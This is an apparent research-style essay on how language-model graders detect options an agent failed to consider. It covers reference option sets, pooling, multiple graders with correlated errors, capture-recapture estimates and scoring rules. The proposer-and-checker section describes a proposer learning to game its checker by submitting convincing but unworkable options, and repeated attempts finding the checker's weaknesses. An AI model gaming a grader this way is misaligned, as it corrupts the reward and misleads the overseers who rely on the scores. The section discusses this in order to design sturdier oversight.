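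In another of the experiments, pairs of students saw each other's parking suggestions as they typed. They produced 41% more suggestions than pairs who worked separately, but about two thirds of the extra ones were minor elaborations, and the overall quality score didn't improve significantly. A grader that starts from the agent's reasoning could likewise list five more ways to ship a component quickly. Writing its own list before reading that reasoning, then extending the list afterwards, would reduce this risk and still let the grader use the clues in the reasoning.

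Extra time alone may add little. Engelmann and Gettys gave their graduate students another week after they had run out of ideas, and the students added an average of 2.3 to the roughly 30 they already had. A model can more easily make many fresh attempts. In the example with familiar and obscure options, ten independent runs would find any given obscure option 65% of the time, but they would almost never find an option that appears in only one run in a thousand.

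Changing the questions is probably more useful than repeating them. The objectives that helped Siebert and Keeney's decision makers could help a grader too. A grader is more likely to list a renegotiated date if it generates options for keeping the main customer happy as well as for getting the component sooner. Web searches can go further, because an account of how other companies dealt with late components may contain options the grader would not have generated itself. Searches are less likely to turn up an option that depends on the details of this launch, such as using the parts already in stock to supply one region.

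A grader that lists more options also has to pick out the good ones. When Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model generate grading criteria from several angles, its recall of the expert criteria rose from 78% to 87%. But when it had to choose 30 criteria from its pool without seeing the experts' list, it kept only 20 to 29% of the expert criteria. Software that could see the experts' list kept 78 to 86% with the same limit, so most of the expert criteria were in the pool and the model failed to select them. A grader that searches more widely could likewise list the renegotiated date but fail to pick it out from dozens of options that weren't worth the agent's time.

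## Giving the grader a reference set of options

A reference option set, $R$, is a list of options that people or models prepare before grading starts. The grader answers a narrow question about each option, such as "Did the agent consider a partial launch?" This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?", which doesn't specify what to look for. If $R$ includes renegotiating the delivery date, the grader can score the launch agent correctly even if it would never generate that option on its own.

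The reported coverage becomes

$$\hat{c} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

If $R$ holds all six responses to the late component, the grader reports 3/6 and names all three omissions, including the two it would have missed on its own. If whoever wrote the list forgot the renegotiated date, the grader reports 3/5. So the hard part, thinking of every option, moves to whoever builds the list, who can at least take longer over it and get help.

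### Listing the facts before checking them

The best evidence for this approach comes from clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, graders without a list of facts could not usefully pick out the notes with omissions, but two methods that listed the facts first did better.

In one method, a model reads the consultation transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 clinically important facts. An audit step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then rates how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The grader judges separately whether each fact is in the note, and a fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

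The other method uses a single GEPA prompt that has the grader list and check the facts in one go. The grader can reason before giving a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight graders without a list | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
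| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

Both methods did better on omissions of critical facts. The pipeline caught 39.7% of these and the single prompt caught 58.9%. The pipeline costs about ten times as much ($0.45 per note compared with $0.046), but roughly 90% of that is for listing and auditing the facts. A developer who tests many agents on the same decision would pay for the list only once.

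The researchers also built their test notes by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour graders that work the same way. To check, they took ten notes on which the pipeline and the best grader without a list disagreed, and showed them to a physician who didn't know which verdict was which. The physician sided with the pipeline on all ten. (The physician was one of the paper's authors.)

The rates changed a lot on real notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which reviewers found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired notes in the test, so both methods flagged more. With a new threshold for real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A developer who tunes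 a grader on invented decisions should expect to retune it on real ones.

Even with a list, the graders missed most omissions when the false-alarm rate was tolerable. Like the graders without a list, they did worst when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

### What the separate checks add

A developer might be tempted to paste the reference set into the grader's prompt and ask for a mark out of ten. The same researchers tried the equivalent with clinical notes, again measuring paired discrimination, where guessing gives 0.5:

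| Grader | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| No list, one overall score | 0.570 |
| List of facts in the prompt, one overall score | 0.634 |
| List of facts, separate verdict on each | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement (0.064 of 0.216), and the separate verdicts account for the rest. The split is rough, because the middle figure comes from a single run and the two lists weren't identical. But even with both the list and a large reasoning budget, the grader reached only 0.699 when it gave one overall score.

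How the verdicts are combined also matters. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so a threshold on the average could barely separate the two. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, it caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. Averaging should hide omissions less in lists of options, because they are shorter. One missing fact in 38 lowers the average by less than three points, while one missing option in six lowers it by 17.

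Padding the list is a bigger danger. A cruder method that listed about 62 facts per consultation, without an audit, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. A reference set full of options no agent needed to consider would likewise fail nearly every agent.

Listing the facts is easier than listing the options, because the facts are all in the transcript and the options have to come from another source. When the researchers had a model extract the facts from consultations they had scripted, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down.

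### Enumerating options with a simulator

In some environments, software can list every action available to an agent, so no model has to propose the options. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, used simulated households and games in which every state has a finite set of permitted actions, including one household state with 31.

Their rule for marking actions as correct is also worth copying. They worked out the shortest plans using a map of only what the agent had already seen. If the agent hadn't yet found an object it needed, the correct actions were those that would reveal new places. The agent therefore never lost marks for failing to use information it didn't have.

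These actions are single steps, such as opening a drawer, but a partial launch takes many steps. With 31 actions available at each step, there are more than 28 million possible sequences of five. A solver could list every combination of carrier, port and date for shipping the component, but it would leave out the renegotiated date unless a programmer had included customers in the model.

A simulator can also show how good an alternative would have been. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) let an agent fail, generated up to four small edits to the failed action, and ran each from a copy of the original state. For example, if a database query for people aged at least 18 had wrongly used "over 18", the system could correct the condition and compare the results. Nobody can rerun a product launch this way. The method also tests only variations on what the agent did, and only after a failure,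 so it would never examine the alternatives if the air freight arrived on time.

### Asking experts

Medicine has the most thorough example of a list that experts have checked. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 100 cases based on real requests by doctors for a specialist's advice. They built a set of options for each case as follows:

1. Eight language models proposed both appropriate and inappropriate actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. This gave 17,278 proposals, with a median of 179 per case.
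2. A physician, with help from two models, merged proposals that were nearly the same, which left 4,249.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less means that a doctor should not.

The physicians could also label actions as equivalent, which helps with the problem of distinctness. If two antibiotics are equally good, a system that recommends one shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the other.

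The researchers then tested 24 AI systems. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to a grader of options. A patient may need the test, the drug and the follow-up appointment, so leaving out any of them can do harm, whereas options in a decision are alternatives, and leaving one out does harm only if it would have been chosen. The medical grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which the systems may not have treated as part of the request.

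The method carries over better than the results. Models are good at producing a large, messy set of proposals, which people can then merge and rate. But each case needed about 127 ratings, which would take more than two hours of physicians' time at a minute per rating. The physicians rated what the models had proposed, so the list could be missing a treatment that none of the eight models suggested.

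Experts could write down their own options before they see the models' proposals. Another part of the study suggests that this would help, because physicians and GPT-5.4 each evidently thought of good actions that the other missed. When Wu and colleagues gave physicians access to the model, adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than either achieved alone.

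### Starting from objectives

A cheaper approach is to ask what the decision maker wants and then look for ways to get it. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, calls this value-focused thinking. For the late component, it might go like this:

| Objective | Options it suggests |
|---|---|
| Get the component sooner | Air freight, second supplier |
| Keep the main customer's business | Renegotiated date, partial launch that serves this customer first |
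| Sell a working product by the launch date | Substitute part, partial launch |
| Avoid extra spending | Delay |

All six responses appear, and a model could produce the list in a few calls. Siebert and Keeney's studies found that objectives helped people think of better alternatives, but no known study measures how complete a model's list becomes when it works this way.

The obvious weakness is that if an objective is missing, the options it would have suggested will be missing too. Without the second row of the table, nobody would think of renegotiating the date. An objective can also be too narrow. A goal of "launch on June 1" in the case file rules out both delaying and renegotiating. Asking why June 1 matters helps. If the main customer is opening a new shop that day, the company only has to supply that one shop on time. For the same reason, the objectives should come from the decision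 maker or the case file rather than from the agent's own statement of the problem, which may be what led it to a narrow set of options.

### Pooling options from many agents

If a developer has already run 50 agents on the same decision, their answers contain a ready-made list. Someone can collect every option that any agent weighed, merge the duplicates and judge which ones were worthwhile. This costs little, but the list will lack any option that all 50 agents missed. (The next section takes up how to estimate the number of options that nobody listed.)

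Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked with lists like this for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but nobody can read half a million documents for each one. So they run many search systems, pool the top results from each, and have people judge only the documents in the pool. They treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

Pooling can be unfair to a new system. If the system finds a relevant document that no earlier system found, it gets no credit, because nobody has judged that document. This problem, called pooling bias, most affects systems that work differently from the ones that built the pool. In 1998 Justin Zobel showed that a pool's quality depends on how varied the contributing systems are and how many results it takes from each, though he found that the pools of the time were fair to systems that had not contributed.

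At least one of those pools is still reliable. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) retested a collection from 1999, which long predates today's search models. They ran five new searches, three of them with neural models, and had people judge 3,842 documents that the original assessors had never seen, of which only 158 were relevant. The new judgments hardly changed the ranking of 134 sets of search results, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.99.

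That pool was unusually good, though, because it took the top 100 results from each of 71 sets, and some of the sets came from people who had refined their searches by hand. These manual searches contributed most of the relevant documents that only one group found. A pool of options from 50 copies of one model would have neither advantage, so it would make sense to use different models and include some lists written by people.

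More recently, in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) compared 11 search systems on four collections, with a language model judging the documents. For each family of systems in turn, they treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This made 19 pairs of systems change places in the rankings across the four collections. All 19 errors disappeared when the model judged those documents too. The extra judging added fairly little work because the systems found many of the same documents, and pooling the documents avoided about two thirds of the judgments that separate evaluations would have needed.

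### When an agent proposes a seventh option

Suppose the reference set has the usual six responses to the late component, and an agent thinks of a seventh. The company still makes an older product that uses the same component, and pausing its production for two weeks would leave enough stock to launch the new product. This option is available, distinct and well worth considering, but it isn't in the reference set.

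| Options the agent weighed | Coverage with six options on the list | Coverage with seven |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, air freight, second supplier | 3/6 = 50% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Delay, air freight, stock from the older product | 2/6 = 33% | 3/7 = 43% |
| All six original options | 6/6 = 100% | 6/7 = 86% |

The first two agents each considered three of the seven worthwhile options. With the old list, the agent that had the original idea is 17 points behind.

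Graders do make this mistake with reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes 26 answers that were correct but didn't match the references. Graders that saw only the references gave them average scores of about 0.3, while graders that saw independently retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, grading by the references wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The lack of a match with the list is therefore only weak evidence against an option, though a match is good evidence that the option is worthwhile.

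A rule for handling new options could work like this:

1. If an agent weighs an option that isn't on the list, hold back its score until someone has judged the option.
2. Judge whether the option was available, distinct and worth weighing, without knowing which agent proposed it. Require evidence, such as the stock records for the older product.
3. If the option passes, add it and give the list a new version number. If it fails, record why, so that nobody has to judge it again.
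4. Check every earlier answer for the new option, then recalculate all the scores.

For 200 earlier answers, the last step takes only 200 short questions, because the verdicts on the other six options still stand. The step is necessary because another agent may have weighed the same option and received no credit for it. Scores from different versions of the list aren't comparable. In the third row of the table, the agent's coverage has fallen by 14 points even though its work hasn't changed.

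For each agent that didn't weigh the new option, coverage on this decision falls to 6/7 of its previous value, so the order of these agents stays the same. Their order could still change when coverage is averaged over many decisions, because each decision's list grows by a different amount. Nelson and colleagues looked for this effect by adding their search systems in 500 random orders, and found that only systems with almost identical scores changed places.

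Agents can also have different options available to them. If an agent had no access to the stock records and no way to ask for them, the grader should not penalize it for failing to consider the seventh option.

### How references change a grader's verdicts

A good reference can make up for a weak grader. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well graders agreed with financial analysts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.48 when it marked single responses without a reference. With references written by people, Phi-4 scored 0.72 and Yi 1.5 34B scored 0.63, even though Yi could answer only 36% of the finance questions itself. So it may be better to spend money on the reference set than on a stronger grader.

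The reference has to be good. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a widely used benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. A list of options written by a model also needs checking before anyone uses it as an answer key.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, confirmed in three languages that graders without a reference give too much credit to wrong answers. In some settings, adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally brought the graders closer to human judgments. This matters for the rule above because a grader deciding whether to admit a new option has no reference for that decision. If it admits too many, the list fills with weak options and every agent's coverage falls. For important decisions, a person should confirm each addition.

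Graders can also ignore a reference that conflicts with their own answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones, which the graders were still supposed to mark by. Llama 3.3 70B marked correctly 96% of the time with the original science answers but only 36% of the time with the replacements. It often rejected an answer that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four sets of questions, so this may be less of a problem with the best current models. Reasoning also seems to help, since one Qwen model's accuracy fell by 49 points on the science questions and its reasoning version's fell by 14.

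The drops were mostly smaller when the wrong answer was plausible. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that plausible but wrong references led graders to reject correct responses. If graders treat options the same way, they will follow a list when it includes an option that sounds sensible but wouldn't work, and resist it when a good option sounds odd, as pausing an older product to free up its components might well do.

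Separate questions should reduce this risk. A grader can answer whether the agent considered pausing the older product even if it rates that option as a bad idea. If it gives one overall mark for the quality of the agent's alternatives, that rating affects the mark. The people who build the list can therefore decide which options are worthwhile, so that the grader only has to check which ones the agent considered.

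### Long lists

Pooling and brainstorming can both produce far more options than anyone needs, and models get worse at choosing between options as the list grows. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists with exactly one correct answer and varied the length. On medical diagnoses, GPT-5.4 did as follows:

| Options on the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% |
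| 160 | 77.5% |
| 320 | 68.0% |
| 640 | 49.0% |

Smaller models fell much further. Phi-4-mini went from 85% with five options to 9% with 160. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did much less damage than adding options, so the extra text wasn't the main cause.

Some of this is because a longer list is harder. A random guess is right one time in five with five options and one time in 640 with 640. But the models also increasingly favoured options near the start of the list, and they had more trouble finding the correct answer the later it appeared.

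A grader that checks one option at a time avoids most of this because it doesn't have to compare options. The problem is more likely to arise when building the list. The models in the medical study proposed a median of 179 actions per case, and a list that long can give GPT-5.4 trouble when it has to pick the best in one go. Lin and colleagues found two remedies that each raised a small model's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. One was to split the list into small groups, pick a winner from each and repeat. The other was to shuffle the list several times and combine the results.

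A reference set needs several good options rather than one winner, so a developer would have to keep more than one option from each group. Shuffling the list needs less adapting. A model is most likely to pass over an option at the end of a long list, so shuffling matters most for options added late, such as the older product's stock.

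## Using several graders

A developer who has no reference set for a decision, or has one that may be incomplete, can use several graders, such as different models or repeated runs of the same model. Averaging their verdicts reduces random error, but merging their lists of omissions matters much more for finding missing options, because the merged list includes those that only some graders noticed.

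### Voting and merging

Suppose three graders review the launch agent's decision. One reports that the agent failed to consider renegotiating the date, and the other two report nothing missing. A majority vote clears the agent by two to one, even though the first grader is right. The other two never considered renegotiating, so their votes shouldn't count against it.

A vote on omissions can even do worse than a single grader. If each grader independently names a given omission with probability 0.3, the chance that at least two out of three name it is

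$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216.$$

A majority vote of independent graders is more accurate than a single grader only if each is right more than half the time, and a grader looking for a missing option usually isn't. If the developer instead merges the graders' lists of missing options, only one grader has to name the option. With three independent graders that each have a 30% chance of naming it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^3$, or 66%.

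Voting becomes useful once a grader has named the option. The developer can merge the lists, then ask every grader, including the two that missed it, whether renegotiating the date was available, distinct and worth weighing. If each of the three graders is right 80% of the time about a named option, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

On the clinical notes, repeated verdicts added little without that first step. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, combining eight answers from one model instead of using a single answer raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average. The gain ranged from 0.009 to 0.052, depending on the instructions and the answer format.

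When the grader scored notes for both accuracy and completeness, combining eight answers raised the share of flawed notes that scored strictly below their clean versions from 27% to 43%. But most of the extra wins had been ties, which already counted as half a success, so paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634. Eight different models might do better than eight runs of one model. The researchers also combined verdicts rather than lists of missing facts.

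### How many omissions a merged list finds

Merging graders' findings works best when what one grader misses is unrelated to what the others miss. If each grader independently names any given omission with probability 0.3, $n$ graders together find a share $1 - 0.7^n$ of the omissions. If instead 40% of the omissions are ones no grader can find, and each grader independently names any given one of the rest with probability 0.5, the share is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^n)$.

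| Graders | Majority vote, no shared blind spots | Merged lists, no shared blind spots | Merged lists, 40% beyond every grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| 9 | 10% | 96% | 60% |

In the last column, no number of graders can get past 60%.

A single grader finds 30% of the omissions whether or not graders share blind spots, so a developer who tests graders one at a time can't tell whether they do. Comparing two graders' lists is more informative, because the second grader names 30% of the omissions the first one named if they share no blind spots and 50% if they do. If two graders each find few omissions but mostly the same ones, a third grader of the same kind is unlikely to add much.

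### Ten attempts by one model

The simplest panel of graders is one model run several times. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested whether a model could make up for its incomplete lists this way. Each model answered ten times, with its word choice made more random. The researchers merged the ten lists, had the same model judge each candidate separately, and kept the ones it accepted. They had predicted this would close the gap between listing and judging.

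| Model | Recall, one attempt | Recall, ten attempts merged | Recall after filtering | F1, one attempt | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 43% | 19% | 0.169 | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 55% | 49% | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 52% | 39% | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 49% | 44% | 0.168 | 0.143 |

The merged lists contained at most 55% of the valid answers. Filtering then removed good candidates along with bad ones, and for three of the four models the final F1 was lower than for a single attempt.

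These figures almost certainly come from the word-meaning task, although the paper's caption labels them as spelling-rule results. The F1 scores for one attempt are close to the word-meaning scores elsewhere in the paper (0.15 to 0.25), while the same models scored 0.26 to 0.48 on spelling rules. In a separate test on spelling rules, the three larger models also recovered 65% to 80% of the right words with only eight attempts. The word-meaning task is closer to finding missing options than the spelling-rule task is, though its F1 scores are probably too low because WordNet lacks some synonyms.

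According to the researchers, the filtering is weak because a model's own proposals are unusually hard for it to judge. In their ordinary judging test, the wrong candidates came from WordNet. In the filtering step, the model had written the wrong candidates itself because it found them plausible enough to list, so asking it whether they are plausible adds little information.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

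Different models should help more, provided that they miss different options. No known study has measured how far graders' missed options overlap, but several have measured how far models' wrong answers do. (The similarity of models' ideas on open-ended requests points the same way.)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

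Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because good models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that is close to merging lists. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed their top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would have left only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of the applicants without an interview. In the simulation, about 20% had none. If the firms are graders and the applicants are options, 20 merged lists covered about 80% of the options instead of nearly all of them. Some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the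 job, though, so the models may have been right to leave them out.

Studies of model judges often express shared errors as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is zero, every judge counts in full. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, however many judges the developer pays for.

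In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges picked the better of two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), judges mainly decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Study | Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
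| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The effective number measures how much noise remains after averaging, not how many omissions a merged list would find. How often every judge fails on the same item is more useful for estimating that. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The three frontier judges in the second row came from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

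Some of the errors that the model graders shared in Kohli's study may be defensible, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and those annotators were badly split on some items. The corresponding effective numbers for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than the model graders' errors do.

Choosing models from different companies is not enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make errors independent. Varying the prompt may not help either. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, judges with different prompt styles shared just as many errors as judges with the same style.

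Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open one was only 0.07, and adding the five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges in the second row, because the weaker models also cast bad votes. This trade-off should be better when merging lists, because a bad suggestion only gives someone one more candidate to check, while a bad vote can overturn a correct verdict. A weak model might also suggest something that all the others missed.

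A developer also needs to know which graders share errors with the agent. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured shared errors among 18 models, giving more weight to failures on easy questions, where two models are less likely to fail together by chance. They gave less weight to verifiers whose errors overlapped with those of other verifiers or the model under review. This weighting was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Overlap with the agent is especially important for omissions, because a grader that misses exactly what the agent misses adds nothing to the merged list.

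Shared errors can also mislead a developer who is comparing two agents. If ten judges each grade 100 cases, the developer may wrongly treat the results as 1,000 independent votes. When Hossain and colleagues counted votes this way to compare two sets of responses, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they treated each case as one observation.

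### Estimating what every grader missed

The overlap between the lists helps estimate how many options are still missing, which the merged list alone doesn't show. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If many of the second group have tags, the population is probably small. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists other uses of this method, called capture–recapture, including estimating the number of faults in a large program. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applied it to incomplete records of what AI agents did.

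Suppose one grader names eight valid options for a decision, another names six, and four are on both lists. Together they have named ten. The second grader named half of the first grader's options, so we might guess that it names about half of all the valid options. If its six are half, there are 12 in total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}} = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of options the two graders named, and $n_{12}$ is the number of options both named. The estimate suggests that two valid options are missing from both lists.

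The estimate depends on the graders being independent and every option being equally easy to name. Suppose there are really 20 valid options, but neither grader can think of eight of them. Both graders are then drawing from the other 12, so their lists may look exactly as they do in the example. The estimate of 12 is correct for the options they can think of but leaves out the other eight.

The estimate is also too low when options are merely harder to think of. Let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the average chances that the first and second graders name an option, and let $C$ be the covariance between their chances across options, which is positive if they find the same options easy. The expected overlap is $N(\bar p \bar q + C)$, so with enough options the estimate comes out at about

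$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar p \bar q}{\bar p \bar q + C}.$$

For example, suppose there are 20 options, ten familiar and ten obscure. Each grader names a familiar option with probability 0.9 and an obscure one with probability 0.1. On average, each grader names ten options and two graders share 8.2, so the estimated total is $100/8.2$, or about 12. The two graders have already named nearly 12 between them, so the merged list looks complete even though about eight options are missing.

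Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the person comparing the lists fails to notice that "agree a later date" and "renegotiate delivery" are the same option, the overlap falls from four to three and the estimate rises from 12 to 16. Worthless options that only one grader names also raise the estimate, so someone should remove them first. Telling one grader to think about suppliers and the other about customers is a sensible way to find more options, but the method then fails because the instructions themselves make the overlap small.

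More lists allow more refined estimates. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies capture–recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict and describes the basic difficulty as extrapolating from the people on the lists to the people on none of them. Adding graders can show that some pairs of graders overlap more than others, but not how many options all of them would miss.

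*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses repeated runs of one model to estimate how many distinct answers it could give but hasn't yet given. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the share of answers that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next answer will be new. If a model has made 40 suggestions and four of them appeared only once, the next suggestion has about a 10% chance of being new. This is a good way to decide when to stop running the same grader. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows why counting the kinds of answer seen so far isn't enough. If some kinds are much more common than others, ten samples will probably miss at least one kind even when there are only five. But both methods estimate only what the model could produce, so they leave out any option it would never produce.

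Agreement between graders can't fill this gap. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, marks from judges who grade answers only as right or wrong can be enough to rank models. But without some correct labels, those marks generally can't determine the models' true scores, however many judges there are. Similarly, a panel might be right that one agent considered more of the good options than another, while no one knows how many both agents missed.

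A capture–recapture estimate is most useful as a warning. If it is well above the number of options on the merged list, and the matching is sound, the list is probably incomplete. If it is close to that number, the list may be complete, or the graders may have missed the same options. To find out which, the developer needs options from outside the panel. For a few decisions, experts could write their own lists, and the developer could count how many of the experts' good options no grader named.

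### Proposers and checkers

A developer can split the grading, having some models propose options the agent neglected and another model check them. This resembles two methods of AI oversight. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. In critique training, a model earns a reward for pointing out flaws that a judge confirms. A proposer would likewise earn a reward for each neglected option that the checker accepts as worthwhile.

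The checker only has to judge options, not think of them. The proposer has an incentive to keep looking after the obvious responses run out. If it gets no reward for options that the agent or another proposer has already named, it also has an incentive to look where the others don't. Only one proposer needs to find an option, and the others can't overrule it. The arrangement still can't find an option that no proposer can think of.

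The checker's mistakes matter more as the number of proposals grows. Suppose the agent missed three good options, and the checker accepts 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. If the proposers submit the three good options and seven bad ones, the checker accepts 2.4 good and 1.4 bad on average, so 63% of the accepted options are real omissions. If they submit the same three with 37 bad ones, it accepts 2.4 good and 7.4 bad on average, and only 24% are real omissions.

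Penalizing proposers for rejected options would discourage this flood. If an accepted option earns one point and a rejected one loses $k$ points, a proposal is worth making only when its chance of acceptance is above $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. A high penalty also discourages good but unusual options, because the proposer may expect the checker to reject them.

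The charge doesn't help when the checker accepts a bad option. Suppose the proposer suggests making the late component at the supplier's second factory, and says that factory has spare capacity. This is specific and directly addresses the delay. But the factory lacks the equipment to make the component, and the case file doesn't mention this. The checker accepts the option, the agent loses marks for neglecting something it could never have done, and the proposer gets a point. If this happens often enough, training teaches the proposer to write convincing options instead of finding good ones.

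Even without training, a proposer that makes many attempts will eventually find the checker's weaknesses. If each bad option has an independent 10% chance of getting past the checker, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will.

Using similar models for both roles probably increases this risk. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kuai and colleagues also found that judges tended to approve too many answers from models whose errors overlapped with theirs. The failed filter in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* was an extreme case because the same model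 filled both roles.

A developer can make the checker harder to fool by requiring evidence for each option, such as a quote from the second factory or a line in the case file. The checker should withhold credit when a fact is missing rather than fill in something plausible. Rewording every option in the same style could also help. People could then audit a sample of the accepted options, and the proposer could lose points for any that prove unworkable. This last step matters most during training, because without it the proposer's reward depends entirely on the checker it is learning to persuade.

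Debate adds an opponent that argues the option wasn't available or wasn't worth weighing. The opponent might find evidence the checker would not have looked for, such as the second factory's equipment list. But it might also persuade the checker to reject the renegotiated date by arguing that customers never accept late delivery, even though this customer had already said the date was flexible. The proposer should therefore be able to reply with evidence, and the checker should decide on that evidence rather than on which side argued better.

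## Turning detected omissions into a score and a reward

A rule for scoring detected omissions should not depend on the grader's list of options being complete, because that list is usually short. If developers also train agents on the score, it has to stay accurate even as the agents learn to do whatever raises it.

### Three scoring rules

A developer could score the launch agent's alternatives in at least three ways. The grader could give one overall mark from 0 to 10. It could list alternatives itself and estimate what share of them the agent considered. Or the agent could start with 10 points and lose one for each omission the grader names, provided a separate check finds that the option was available, distinct and worth considering.

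The agent weighed three of the six worthwhile responses. Two of the rules give these scores, depending on how many of the other three the grader can name:

| Omissions the grader names | Estimated coverage | Score after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3/6 = 50% | 7 |
| Partial launch only | 3/4 = 75% | 9 |
| None | 3/3 = 100% | 10 |

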